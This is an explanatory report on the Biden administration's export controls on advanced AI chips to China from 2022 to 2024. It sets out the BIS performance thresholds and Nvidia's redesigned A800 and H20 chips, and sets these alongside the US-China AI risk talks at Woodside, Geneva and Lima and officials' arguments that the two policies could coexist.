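# Chip export controls and AI risk talks with China under the Biden administration, 2022–2024

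## What were the two policies, and what would it mean for them to coexist?

Between October 2022 and December 2024, the administration of US President Joe Biden pursued two policies toward China on artificial intelligence (AI). The first was chip controls, export rules that required a license to send China advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them. The US government usually refused these licenses. The second was talks with the Chinese government about the risks of AI. These began when Biden met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The two leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). One round of talks followed, in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must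 control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The two policies appeared to work against each other. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, gave slowing China's "development of advanced AI" with military potential as one of its two objectives in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). Over the same months, the White House was asking the Chinese government to help make advanced AI safer.

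### Why chips matter for AI

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run the system, and it comes mainly from specialized chips. Around 2010–2012, researchers began training neural networks on graphics processors, which allowed much larger networks. Since then, general performance has improved fairly predictably as developers have used more compute. Training a leading model often takes thousands of chips working together in one data center. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

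A government that wants to slow or steer another country's AI has a practical reason to target chips, because they are physical objects that a seller can decline to ship, while anyone can copy a dataset or a trained model and send it abroad at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues add that large clusters of chips are hard to hide because they draw so much power, that officials can count chips and measure their performance, and that very few firms control the key steps of production. One such step is extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on silicon.

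The same authors concede that their focus on deep learning, which needs especially large amounts of compute, biases them toward finding compute important. They also warn that small specialized models can be dangerous, and that restrictions give the excluded country a reason to evade them or to build its own supply. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that such restrictions work only while the supply chain stays centralized. China was already trying to change that. Its government issued a national semiconductor policy in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

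Rivals could also use compute to cooperate. Sastry and colleagues discuss mechanisms such as an international registry of AI chips and a system in which several parties must consent before anyone starts a risky training run. So the two governments might one day want to make agreements about the same hardware that Washington was withholding from China.

### What an export control is, and what BIS does

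An export control is a rule that stops people from sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without government permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deals mostly with dual-use items, meaning commercial goods that also have military uses. Relatively few dual-use exports need a license, according to a BIS overview. Whether one does depends on the item's technical characteristics, destination, end user and intended use. The same chip might therefore need a license for China but not for an ally. In restricting chips, Washington was worried about military uses of AI. In the BIS release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), officials argued that advanced AI could speed up military planning and decisions and help with electronic warfare.

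An exporter who needs a license applies to BIS. Commerce and, if they choose to take part, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State each make a recommendation, and BIS then approves the application, denies it or returns it without action. This account comes from *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). How strict a control is in practice depends heavily on the policy reviewers follow. Under a "presumption of denial", applicants should expect to be refused. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS adopted that presumption for equipment going to Chinese-owned advanced chip plants. BIS also maintains the Entity List of foreign organizations to which exporters need a license to send specified goods. BIS has a modest staff. GAO counted 585 funded positions in fiscal year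 2024, including 218 in the branch that reviews licenses and writes rules, one more than in 2013.

Washington can impose an export control alone, which is what matters most for the comparison with the talks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acts under a US statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its restrictions on chipmaking equipment took effect on the day it filed them, October 7, 2022. The rules also cover some goods that foreign companies make abroad. Beijing's cooperation matters for inspections, because BIS officials visit foreign buyers to check how they use American goods, and a host government can block those visits. BIS responded to that problem, also on October 7, by announcing that sustained obstruction could put a company on the Entity List.

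Before October 2022, Washington had restricted sales to particular Chinese firms. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats that month as the decisive shift because the rules then began to target the compute behind the most capable AI systems.

### Official talks, Track 2 and readouts

Talks are official when the participants represent their governments. In Geneva, the US delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which includes BIS. The Chinese delegation came from five government bodies and an office of the Communist Party. The US National Security Council's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (Watson, 2024) lists both delegations.

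Track 2 talks are held between non-officials of two countries, such as scholars and former officials. The Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 onward, are a well-known example. Participants can try out ideas that no government has approved, but they cannot commit anyone to anything. Official delegates say less because their words may count as their government's position, but what they say can lead to a commitment. Including Track 2 makes US–China contact on AI look much more extensive, so separating it from official talks helps in judging what the governments achieved.

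After an official meeting, each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout, which the other side need not have approved. A readout is good evidence of what a government wanted the public to know, but much weaker evidence of what happened in the room. In the Geneva summaries, for example, Watson reported that the US had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but did not mention that China had complained. China's foreign ministry reported that its side had taken a "stern stance" on US "restrictions and pressure", according to the Associated Press article *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024).

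The evidence is better when both governments' accounts include the same point. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), on the Lima meeting, contains the sentence about human control over nuclear weapons, and the newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary echoed it.

### The two policies side by side

| Date | Chip controls | AI risk talks | US source |
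|---|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them | | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| October 17, 2023 | BIS widens the restrictions and closes loopholes | | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| November 15, 2023 | | Woodside: Biden and Xi endorse government talks on AI risk | White House |
| May 14, 2024 | | Geneva: the two governments hold their first AI risk talks | Watson |
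| November 16, 2024 | | Lima: Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | White House |
| December 2, 2024 | BIS adds controls on chipmaking tools and advanced memory, and puts 140 more organizations on the Entity List | | Bureau of Industry and Security |

The gaps between these dates are short. BIS set November 16, 2023 as the effective date for its revised chip rule, which turned out to be the day after Woodside. It issued another update in April 2024. That month, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed in Beijing to hold the Geneva meeting, according to a Reuters report by Martina and Hunnicutt, *UPDATE 1-US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. The December 2024 package came sixteen days after Lima.

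The dates show that the two policies overlapped, but not whether anyone in either government adjusted one policy to suit the other. Rules of this length take months to write, and the Woodside and Lima meetings both fell in the week of the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, whose dates neither policy determined.

### Compartmentalization and issue linkage

Rivals with several disputes can handle them in two broad ways. Compartmentalization means keeping one issue separate, so that progress on it does not depend on the other disputes. Divorced parents compartmentalize when they fight over the house in court but still hand over the children on time every Friday. Issue linkage makes progress on one issue conditional on concessions on another. The parents' disputes become linked if one parent refuses to discuss the summer holidays until the other drops the claim to the house.

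Washington approached the Geneva talks on AI as separate from its export controls. US officials stressed beforehand that American policies would not be up for negotiation, as Martina and Hunnicutt reported. The White House readout of the Woodside meeting fits this approach, since it lists "export control enforcement" among the subjects for working-level consultations, well away from the sentence on AI talks.

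The debate over which approach is wiser continued after the Biden administration. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want export controls kept out of the AI dialogue that the two countries agreed to in 2026. They oppose a clear case of linkage, in which the US would let China have more powerful chips in exchange for China restraining its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. They would rather have technical officials compare methods for testing and containing risky models, with each side acting for its own reasons.

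Compartmentalization works only if both governments keep to it. Either can link the issues by refusing to meet until it gets what it wants, and the other cannot prevent this. There are also many possible positions between compartmentalization and linkage. For example, delegates may spend half a session protesting chip rules without making further talks conditional on any change to them. Such a protest uses up time and goodwill, but it is something the talks can survive, while a condition can end them.

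### Three meanings of "coexist"

In the weakest sense, the chip controls and the AI risk talks coexist if both run at the same time. Meetings that go ahead while the rules remain in force are evidence that they do. It would be evidence against coexistence if Beijing cancelled or refused a meeting because of the controls, or if Washington suspended a rule so that a meeting could take place. Whether one meeting is enough is debatable. Keaten (2024), in *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence*, described Geneva as the first meeting under an intergovernmental dialogue, and "dialogue" suggests more than one. A single meeting shows that the delegations could meet under the controls, but only repeated rounds would show that a process could last under them.

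A more ambitious claim is that the talks produce results despite the controls, but this depends on what counts as a result. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) reports that a senior US official, speaking anonymously before the Geneva meeting, said the talks would be an exchange of views and would not focus on "any particular deliverables". By that standard, holding the talks was almost enough to make them a success.

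A harder test is whether the two governments say something together that they had not said before. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, claimed they did so in Lima, telling reporters at a White House briefing that the US and China had never before made their statement on nuclear weapons. An even harder test is whether either government changes what it does. A new statement may count for little on that test because, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, neither country's decision to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons depended on the other's. A channel for reporting AI accidents, shared testing methods, or a policy change that participants trace back to the talks would be evidence of real output. Readouts that restate old positions would be evidence against it.

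If the AI talks produced little, the chip controls were not necessarily the cause, since the subject was new and the governments had little time. Biden and Xi also revived cooperation on military communication and illegal drugs at the Woodside meeting, while the same chip controls were in place. If those efforts made progress and the AI talks did not, general resentment over chips is a poor explanation for the difference. The comparison is imperfect, though, because chips have far more to do with AI than with fentanyl.

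In the most demanding sense, the two policies coexist only if neither weakens the other. The controls would weaken the talks if they led Beijing to use the sessions mainly to protest, keep its technical experts away, or see talk of AI safety as one more way to hold China back. Chinese statements, the makeup of the delegations and participants' later accounts are all evidence on this point. The talks would weaken the controls if Washington delayed or softened a rule to protect a meeting. That is much harder to detect, because a rule that BIS drafted but never issued leaves little public trace. When Washington issues tough new controls soon after a summit, as it did in December 2024, that is evidence that the talks did not stop the controls from tightening. But officials may still have dropped something tougher or waited until the summit was over.

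"Weakens" also implies a comparison with how the talks would have gone under looser controls, or how the controls would have looked without the talks. No one can observe either. The closest available comparison is with the period after January 2025, when US chip policy changed, although the president and much else about the relationship also changed.

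## What did the chip controls restrict, and how were they tightened?

BIS issued the chip controls in three main packages, in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Each package covered both chips and the machines used to make them, because Chinese companies could otherwise have bought the machines and made their own chips. Some companies quickly adapted by designing chips that fell just short of the thresholds, and others by buying through subsidiaries in third countries. BIS wrote much of the 2023 and 2024 packages in response.

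### October 2022: chips, machines and people

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required exporters to have a license to send China chips that could both do a great deal of arithmetic and exchange data quickly with other chips. Chips that met only one of these conditions did not meet the new threshold.

BIS measured a chip's arithmetic performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and set the threshold at 4,800. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, so multiplying by length makes fast, rough arithmetic comparable with slower, more precise arithmetic. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or with 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

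The threshold for data exchange was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting traffic in both directions but excluding most traffic to memory. This interconnect speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that keep passing intermediate results to each other. If the connections are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting.

To prevent manufacturers from slowing a chip's connections in software and leaving the buyer to undo the change, BIS also covered chips "programmable to have" the restricted speed. It was more lenient about processing performance, counting a chip's general speed rather than the higher figure manufacturers often advertise, which the chip reaches only when many of the numbers it processes are zeros.

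BIS listed particular chipmaking machines that needed a license. It also required a license for any item, even one that exporters could otherwise ship freely, from anyone who knew it would help an advanced fabrication plant, or fab, in China produce chips. BIS counted a fab as advanced if it made processors of the 14- or 16-nanometer generation or better, or memory chips beyond comparable limits. Fabs in China owned by American companies, or by companies from certain allied countries, could expect a case-by-case review instead of a refusal.

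Chipmaking machines need regular servicing, so BIS restricted people as well. The rule applied to "US persons", including citizens, permanent residents and American companies. They now needed a license to ship items to advanced Chinese fabs, arrange such shipments or service equipment there, even when the items fell outside US export rules. An American engineer who repaired a Japanese machine in one of these fabs without a license could therefore break the law.

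The legal basis for this part was a power to stop Americans from supporting weapons of mass destruction. BIS applied it to work only distantly related to weapons, such as repairing chipmaking machines, by citing "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government's strategy of removing barriers between civilian and military industry. BIS argued that this strategy makes it hard for outsiders to tell which goods will end up in weapons programs, so it required a license even when the American involved could not determine the final use.

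Factories outside the United States make many of these chips, so BIS also used foreign direct product rules, under which Washington claims authority over goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or tools. It created one rule for advanced chips bound for China and another for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. It also widened an existing rule for 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List. These organizations included the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, several national supercomputing centers, and the National University of Defense Technology. BIS had found in 2015 that the university used American processors to build supercomputers that US officials believed were being used for nuclear weapons work.

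The limits on US persons took effect on October 12 and those on chips and supercomputers on October 21, all within two weeks of the restrictions on machines (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2022). BIS expected the restrictions to add about 1,700 license applications a year. In January 2023 it extended the controls to Macau, a Chinese territory with its own customs regime, because buyers might route goods through it to the mainland (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023).

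### October 2023: a new way to measure chips

After a year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had found several gaps in the 2022 controls. It reported in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the 2022 thresholds could train AI models nearly as well as the chips it had restricted. Press reports had also identified Chinese companies that bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries, and others that used them in data centers abroad.

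BIS answered the redesigned chips by dropping the interconnect test. A manufacturer could no longer escape the rule by slowing a chip's connections. In place of the old pair of tests BIS put two measures of the chip's arithmetic:

total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

performance density = total processing performance ÷ die area in square millimeters

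The factor of 2 reflects that a multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. Total processing performance is therefore the same quantity as the 2022 measure, with clearer instructions for calculating it, and BIS kept the main threshold at 4,800. The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only silicon with modern three-dimensional transistors counts toward the die area.

| Group | A chip belongs to it if either condition holds | What a seller of data-center chips to China faces |
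|---|---|---|
| Most powerful chips | Total processing performance of at least 4,800; or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92 | A license requirement and a presumption of denial |
| Less powerful chips | Total processing performance from 2,400 to just under 4,800, with a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92; or at least 1,600, with a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 | A notice to BIS, which has 25 days to decide whether the sale can go ahead without a license |

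BIS added the density measure to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. Suppose a manufacturer took a chip with a total processing performance of 5,000 and a density of 6 and cut it in half. Each half would score only 2,500, well below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be 6, so it would stay in the most restricted group. If the manufacturer cut the same chip into quarters, however, each piece would score 1,250, and none of the rule's conditions apply below 1,600. A buyer would then have to connect four times as many chips, which would take more money and power but is possible.

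The rule also did not restrict chips that manufacturers neither design nor market for data centers, such as those in gaming computers, as long as they scored below 4,800. Companies could export more powerful chips of this kind to China after the same 25-day notice. BIS wanted to restrict AI training without also restricting ordinary consumer products as they improved.

To limit purchases through third countries, BIS extended the license requirement beyond China and Macau to many other countries that it considered possible channels for diversion. Most buyers in those countries could expect approval, but companies headquartered in China and their subsidiaries could not, wherever the subsidiaries were located. BIS did less to limit the renting of computing power over the internet. It asked cloud companies to comment on possible further rules, such as requiring them to verify their customers'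 identities.

A separate rule issued the same day added machines to the equipment controls and extended those controls from China and Macau to all countries under a US arms embargo.

BIS published these changes with its replies to 43 public comments, some of which made good points. One commenter argued that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule, and that other companies would either break it by accident or give up lawful sales to be safe. BIS denied that the rule was that hard to follow but simplified the chip thresholds anyway. A member of Congress passed on a company's warning that Chinese and other foreign producers would replace American sellers. BIS said it shared the concern about acting alone and would keep the controls as focused as it could. It answered complaints about the lack of notice by saying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire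 key machines and stockpile parts.

Another commenter warned that some Americans might get around the limits on their work by giving up their nationality to keep helping China build advanced chips. BIS strongly discouraged this but noted that it had no authority over immigration. In the same replies, it conceded that some of the work it was restricting might have no connection with weapons of mass destruction. It thought the possibility of a connection was significant enough to require a license, and invited applicants to argue otherwise.

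The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, lists the chip rule's effective date as November 17, 2023, rather than November 16. November 17 was two days after the Woodside meeting.

### Three Nvidia chips and two sets of thresholds

The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's leading AI chips, and three of its products show how the thresholds worked. The A100 was its main data-center chip at the start of the 2020s. Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers after the October 2022 rule, and the H20 after the October 2023 rule.

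| | A100 | A800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | 624 | 624 | 296 |
| Total processing performance | 4,992 | 4,992 | 2,368 |
| Interconnect speed (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 900 |
| Die area (mm²) | 826 | 826 | about 814 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Did it meet the October 2022 thresholds? | Yes | No | No |
| Did it meet the October 2023 thresholds? | Yes | Yes | No |

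The speeds and die areas for the A100 and A800 come from Nvidia's specifications. The H20 figures come from trade reporting and are a little less certain.

The A100's processing performance score was 624 × 8 = 4,992, just over the 4,800 threshold, and its interconnect ran at exactly 600 GB/s. It met both conditions of the 2022 rule, so sales to China needed a license. For the A800, Nvidia kept the same processing speed but cut the interconnect to 400 GB/s, which took the chip outside the rule. Chinese developers could still buy a chip that calculated as fast as the A100, although large groups of A800s worked together less efficiently.

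In October 2023 BIS dropped interconnect as a criterion, and the A800's score of 4,992 put it in the most restricted group. If Nvidia had slowed the chip's arithmetic by about 4 percent, its score and density would both have fallen below that group's limits. The A800 would then have been in the less powerful group, where selling it to China still required notifying BIS.

To avoid even the notice, Nvidia had to make its next chip score much lower. It reportedly built the H20 on the same large die as its flagship H100, with most of the arithmetic capacity switched off. The H20's score was 296 × 8 = 2,368, about 1 percent below the 2,400 at which the less powerful group begins. Dividing that score by an area of about 814 square millimeters gives a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 at which chips scoring between 1,600 and 2,400 needed a notice to BIS. The H20 therefore required neither a license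 nor a notice.

The H20 has roughly 15 percent of the H100's total processing performance, so the controls left Chinese developers worse off for training. But BIS had stopped counting interconnect speed, and its threshold measured only arithmetic, so Nvidia was able to give the H20 a faster interconnect than the A100's, along with large, fast memory. These features matter a great deal for running a trained model, because the chip then spends much of its time moving data. Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China when Biden left office.

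### December 2024: memory, machines and foreign factories

By late 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was worried about what China could make for itself as well as what it could buy. According to its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the Chinese government had responded to the equipment controls by paying for semiconductor research, building additional plants and funding domestic producers of chipmaking machines. Chinese fabs had meanwhile kept buying machines from other countries, and many of these machines still depended on American technology. This was evidence that the controls had pushed China to spend heavily on replacements but had not stopped its fabs from importing equipment.

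In December 2024, BIS began requiring a license to send high-bandwidth memory to China. This was the most important new item on the list. Manufacturers stack this memory in layers and place it beside a processor so that data can move between them very quickly. Large AI models need it because even a fast processor sits idle when data arrives too slowly. A Chinese company that designed its own AI chip would therefore still need a supply of this memory. The rule did not cover memory already built into a processor, so the H20 stayed on sale.

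BIS also extended the controls to more machines, along with their software and related know-how. The law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports eight new and eight revised entries on the US control list, across memory, equipment, software and technology. BIS clarified that the digital keys that unlock controlled software need a license whenever the software does. Otherwise, a Chinese chip designer with an old copy of a restricted American program might have kept renewing it.

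To deal with the imported machines, BIS wrote two more foreign direct product rules. One covers certain advanced chipmaking machines bound for China or another embargoed destination. The other covers a wider range of equipment, but only when particular companies on the Entity List are involved. Both rules reach very far because a foreign machine can fall under US authority merely by containing a chip made with American tools. Almost any modern chipmaking machine contains a chip, and BIS found American tools so common in chip factories that it told exporters to presume every chip was made with at least one.

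The rules covered less in practice than on paper because BIS exempted equipment suppliers in a list of countries whose governments could restrict the same machines themselves. The list included Japan and the Netherlands, where the main competitors of American toolmakers are based. Washington was relying on allied governments to restrict the exempted suppliers. The exemption did not cover subsidiaries of Chinese companies in the listed countries.

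BIS added 140 organizations to the Entity List on the same day and changed 14 existing entries, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2024). The additions were partly a response to exporters, who had asked the government to identify the Chinese fabs that made advanced chips. Since 2022, anyone selling to a Chinese fab had been responsible for finding this out, and fabs do not always disclose it. BIS now named some of these fabs but warned that exporters still had to check customers who were not on the list.

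Exporters had until December 31, 2024 to comply with most of the new equipment and memory controls. China responded before that deadline by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in electronics and weapons, the law firm Holland & Knight (2024) reported.

### Smaller steps in 2024 and January 2025

Between the main packages, BIS made narrower changes. In April 2024 it issued corrections and clarifications to the 2023 rules. On May 7 the Commerce Department confirmed that it had revoked some licenses for sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, but Washington had allowed some sales to continue. The American chipmakers Intel and Qualcomm disclosed that they had lost licenses. These covered chips for consumer products such as laptops and phones, so revoking them had little direct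 effect on AI training, but it showed that Washington was willing to act visibly against a leading Chinese company a week before the Geneva talks.

The administration issued two more rules in its last days, in January 2025. In one, the Bureau of Industry and Security required companies that manufacture or package advanced chips for other firms to carry out extra checks. These manufacturers work from a customer's design and may not know who is behind an order, so a restricted Chinese company could order through an intermediary.

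In the other, the AI diffusion rule, BIS extended the license requirement for the most powerful AI chips to the whole world and divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy with few limits. China and other countries under US arms embargoes stayed under a presumption of denial. The remaining countries, most of the world, were each limited to roughly 50,000 leading chips over 2025–2027, though trusted companies could obtain more if they met security requirements.

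The same rule restricted the weights of the most advanced AI models for the first time. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The restriction covered unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS was again widening its controls to prevent diversion, from sales to China, to sales through neighboring countries, to sales anywhere. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the diffusion rule, but the Trump administration announced on May 13 that it would rescind the rule.

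This history helps explain why the controls kept tightening while the two governments were arranging to talk. Any fixed threshold lets manufacturers work out what they may still sell, and within months of each rule Nvidia had a product that complied with it. BIS also built revision into its procedure by issuing its main rules as "interim final" rules, which take effect while the agency is still collecting comments. In December 2024 it was still working through comments on the 2023 package. Holding off on tighter controls to protect the talks would have meant leaving open gaps that officials had already found and described.

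### BIS's reasons, and whether AI safety was among them

BIS gave much the same reasons for all three packages. In 2022 it argued that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous military systems, and design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It added that China used AI to watch its own citizens "without regard for basic human rights". In 2023 it put more weight on the most advanced AI models, whose uses ranged from automatic targeting to cyberattacks. By December 2024 it was also making an economic and strategic argument, as well as a military one, that China's effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry harmed the technological leadership of the United States and its allies.

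In these explanations BIS did not cite AI safety as such. It did not argue, for example, that slower progress in China would leave more time to make AI reliable, or that a powerful system might escape its developers' control. BIS came closest in the December 2024 package, where it warned that large AI models could make it easier for people without expertise to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or to build cyberweapons. Researchers who study frontier AI risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable AI systems through misuse or loss of human control, worry about this kind of misuse. BIS also mentioned tools with "increasingly autonomous capabilities relevant to national security applications", but that phrase appears in a list of national security threats, and reading it as a warning about loss of control is a stretch.

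When BIS promised a case-by-case review of license applications in 2022, it listed three factors: the level of the technology, the buyer's customers and the buyer's plans for complying with the rules. It did not offer Chinese developers easier access to chips for making their AI safer, such as by testing their models carefully or accepting outside inspection.

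## Why did the administration think it could restrict chips and discuss AI risk at the same time?

BIS did not present the chip controls as an AI safety measure, so officials had to explain separately how the controls fitted with the AI risk talks. Most of the explanation came from Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, in speeches and interviews from September 2022 onward. He argued, roughly, that compute largely decides who leads in AI, so the United States should keep the best chips from China. He wanted to restrict only a few technologies so that most trade and diplomacy could continue. In his view, competition over those technologies was dangerous, which made talks more necessary, and Washington could hold them without negotiating over the chip controls.

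### A large lead and a small yard

For years, US officials had followed what Sullivan called a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. He abandoned that approach three weeks before the first chip controls, arguing in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced processors and memory chips. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, he explained that even before the release of ChatGPT, officials were convinced that AI would transform almost everything and that compute was central to leading in it.

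Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, also used the phrase "small yard, high fence". The yard is the set of technologies that Washington restricts, and the height of the fence is how strictly it restricts them. In a speech at the Brookings Institution, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), he said the restrictions covered a "narrow slice of technology" and a few countries that were challenging the United States militarily. He denied that the restrictions were a "technology blockade", as Beijing called them, and pointed out that US trade with China had just set a record.

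The Wire China's interviewer suggested to Sullivan that the two phrases seemed quite different. Sullivan replied that the large lead applied inside the yard, and that China could still buy many kinds of chips for games and consumer electronics. His answer is consistent, but it makes the policy sound milder than it was. In his 2022 speech, he had called computing one of three "force multipliers" for all of technology and suggested that about a fifth of technologies would decide four-fifths of America's success. When he defended the controls in Lima in November 2024, he stressed how small a fraction of trade they affected (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). But if compute matters as much as he believed, the share of trade is the wrong measure, because restricting compute can do a great deal of damage while affecting very little trade.

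The "small yard" of restricted technologies also grew. Sullivan said in January 2024 that the world should expect regular updates, because officials were applying constant standards to changing technology. This is a fair description of the October 2023 chip rule, which kept the main performance threshold. It fits the AI diffusion rule of January 2025 less well, because that rule extended the license requirement to the whole world. Some officials had always wanted a bigger yard. Ben Buchanan, who became the White House special adviser on AI, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, that his view was "always maximalist". He would have restricted high-bandwidth memory earlier, for example, but accepted that Sullivan had to balance other concerns. The size of the yard was therefore partly a compromise inside the administration, and Beijing had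 little reason to expect it to stay fixed.

Sullivan also wanted a small yard to limit retaliation. He told The Wire China that the administration wanted to show Beijing that it could go further and was choosing not to. He credits this approach with keeping China's response, which included restrictions on minerals such as gallium and germanium, at a level Washington could handle. This is the closest he comes to explaining why Beijing would put up with the controls and keep talking. The evidence is suggestive at best, because Beijing may have held back for its own reasons, such as protecting its exporters.

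### Why competition was supposed to require talks

In the Brookings speech, Sullivan argued that both countries had to keep "open lines of communication even as we take actions to compete". He listed climate, economic stability, health security and food security as problems they should work on together, but not AI. By January 2024, when he spoke at the event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of U.S.-China Relations*, he had added the risks of AI. Officials thus extended an existing argument for talking to a rival to a new subject. This was less simple than it looked, because the dispute over chips was also a dispute about AI, while in talks about climate it was only a distraction.

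In his 2024 speech, Sullivan described how the policy had worked in practice. Relations were very poor at the start of 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States. Starting in May, the administration sent a series of senior officials to meet their Chinese counterparts, and it kept updating the controls while they traveled. The officials explained what the measures were for and denied that Washington was trying to undermine China's prosperity. According to Sullivan, they also told Beijing in advance where the chip rules were heading. These warnings could not make the rules welcome, but they made a new rule less likely to surprise Beijing and derail a meeting.

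Officials had some grounds for thinking they could do both, because chip controls had not stopped Biden and Xi from meeting. The two leaders met in Bali about five weeks after the October 2022 controls, and at Woodside about four weeks after those of October 2023. When Beijing did break off contacts, it did so over other disputes. In August 2022 it suspended talks on military matters, climate and other issues after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. But that suspension also showed that Beijing was willing to punish Washington for one dispute by cancelling talks about another.

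After the speech, Stephen Hadley, a former national security adviser to George W. Bush, pressed Sullivan on Washington's repeated denials that it wanted to hold back China's economy. He asked whether it should admit that some of its security measures would hurt that economy anyway. Sullivan answered that the administration had become more open about its measures, and that China had long used national security to justify steps that harmed American companies. Both points may be true, but he did not dispute the harm. He defended the controls by their intent, while a government subject to them will judge them mainly by their effects.

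Sullivan put the argument for talks most strongly after leaving office. In a January 2026 article carried by the Indian newspaper Mint, he wrote that diplomacy was essential "precisely because of this intense competition". He gave the example of terrorists using AI against either country, for instance to design biological weapons. He also warned that armed forces using AI to make faster decisions could stumble into a war that neither government wanted, and that a powerful system might pursue aims its makers never intended. In each case both countries could suffer, whichever was ahead. The danger of an accidental war also seems to rise as the competition intensifies, because each military has more reason to hurry.

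This is a good argument for the two governments to talk, but it does not show that the talks will succeed, since rivals can badly need an agreement and still be unable to reach one. Sullivan did not promise much. He thought even modest contact was better than none, and in Lima he described the alternative as a long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would fail to agree on "basically anything" in either field.

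### Talking about the controls without bargaining over them

The administration's most direct attempt to put this into practice was the export control enforcement information exchange, which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and her Chinese counterpart, Wang Wentao, agreed to in Beijing on August 28, 2023. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's Meeting with Minister of Commerce* describes the exchange as a way to reduce misunderstanding of US national security policies. At the same meeting, the ministers set up a working group on commercial issues to "seek solutions" on trade and investment, but the readout does not use that phrase for the export control exchange.

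Raimondo called the new channel an "information exchange" rather than a working group. The wording was deliberate, or at least convenient, since four senior Republicans had just complained in a letter that it would be "deeply inappropriate" for China to have any influence over the controls, as Swanson and Bradsher reported in the New York Times. An official told the same reporters that the exchange would cover how the US enforces its regulations. "We are not compromising or negotiating in matters of national security," Raimondo said, according to PBS's *U.S., China agree to talk export controls*, but Reuters (2023) noted that the exchange gave Beijing a possible place to raise its concerns.

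The exchange first met the next day, at China's Ministry of Commerce, with Matthew Axelrod, the top enforcement official at BIS, leading the American side. One subject was how the United States expected BIS inspections of foreign buyers to work (Export Compliance Daily, 2023). The exchange could therefore help Washington enforce the rules that Beijing opposed. The same day, Chinese leaders asked Raimondo to reduce the controls and she refused, according to *Gina Raimondo's double message to China* (McDonald, 2023). BIS tightened the chip rules seven weeks later.

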